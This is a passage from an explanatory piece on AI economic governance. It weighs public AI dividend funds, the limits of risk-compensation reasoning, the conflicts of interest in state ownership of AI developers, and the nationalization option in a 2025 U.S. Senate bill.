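A fund that owned a tenth of AI companies worth $10 trillion and paid out 4 per cent of its value each year would distribute $40 billion a year, or about $120 for each American. To pay every American $650, it would need to own more than half of the companies. If it shared the $40 billion among everyone in the world, each person would receive about $5. The value of the companies might multiply if AI transformed the economy, but the danger might grow too. The $130,000 in the last row is not a realistic price, because the rate comes from workers who accept small risks,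 and people usually demand far more for large ones.

Workers who accept extra pay for a dangerous job can leave it, but nobody could decline the risk from AI by returning the dividend. A worldwide scheme based on what people would accept would also pay the poor least, because they settle for less money, and so make them the cheapest people to endanger. A dividend can distribute gains more fairly among people who have already agreed to a risk, but it cannot replace their agreement.

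Public ownership would also change the government's interests. A state that depended on AI dividends to balance its budget, and whose voters expected a cheque each year, would find it harder to halt a profitable model. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and Congress split it up in 1974 largely for that reason. Any public fund would be safer if it held non-voting shares and the safety regulator had no part in managing it.

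Full state ownership is the extreme version. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a federal testing programme for advanced AI. As introduced, the bill would have the programme draw up options for overseeing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arrive, including "potential nationalization". A state that owned the developers could end the race among them and order a training run stopped, and citizens would gain through the public budget. But citizens would lose an outside regulator, and government immunity could make it harder to sue. A few officials, rather than a few executives, would decide whether to take the risk, and people in other countries would have no more say than before.
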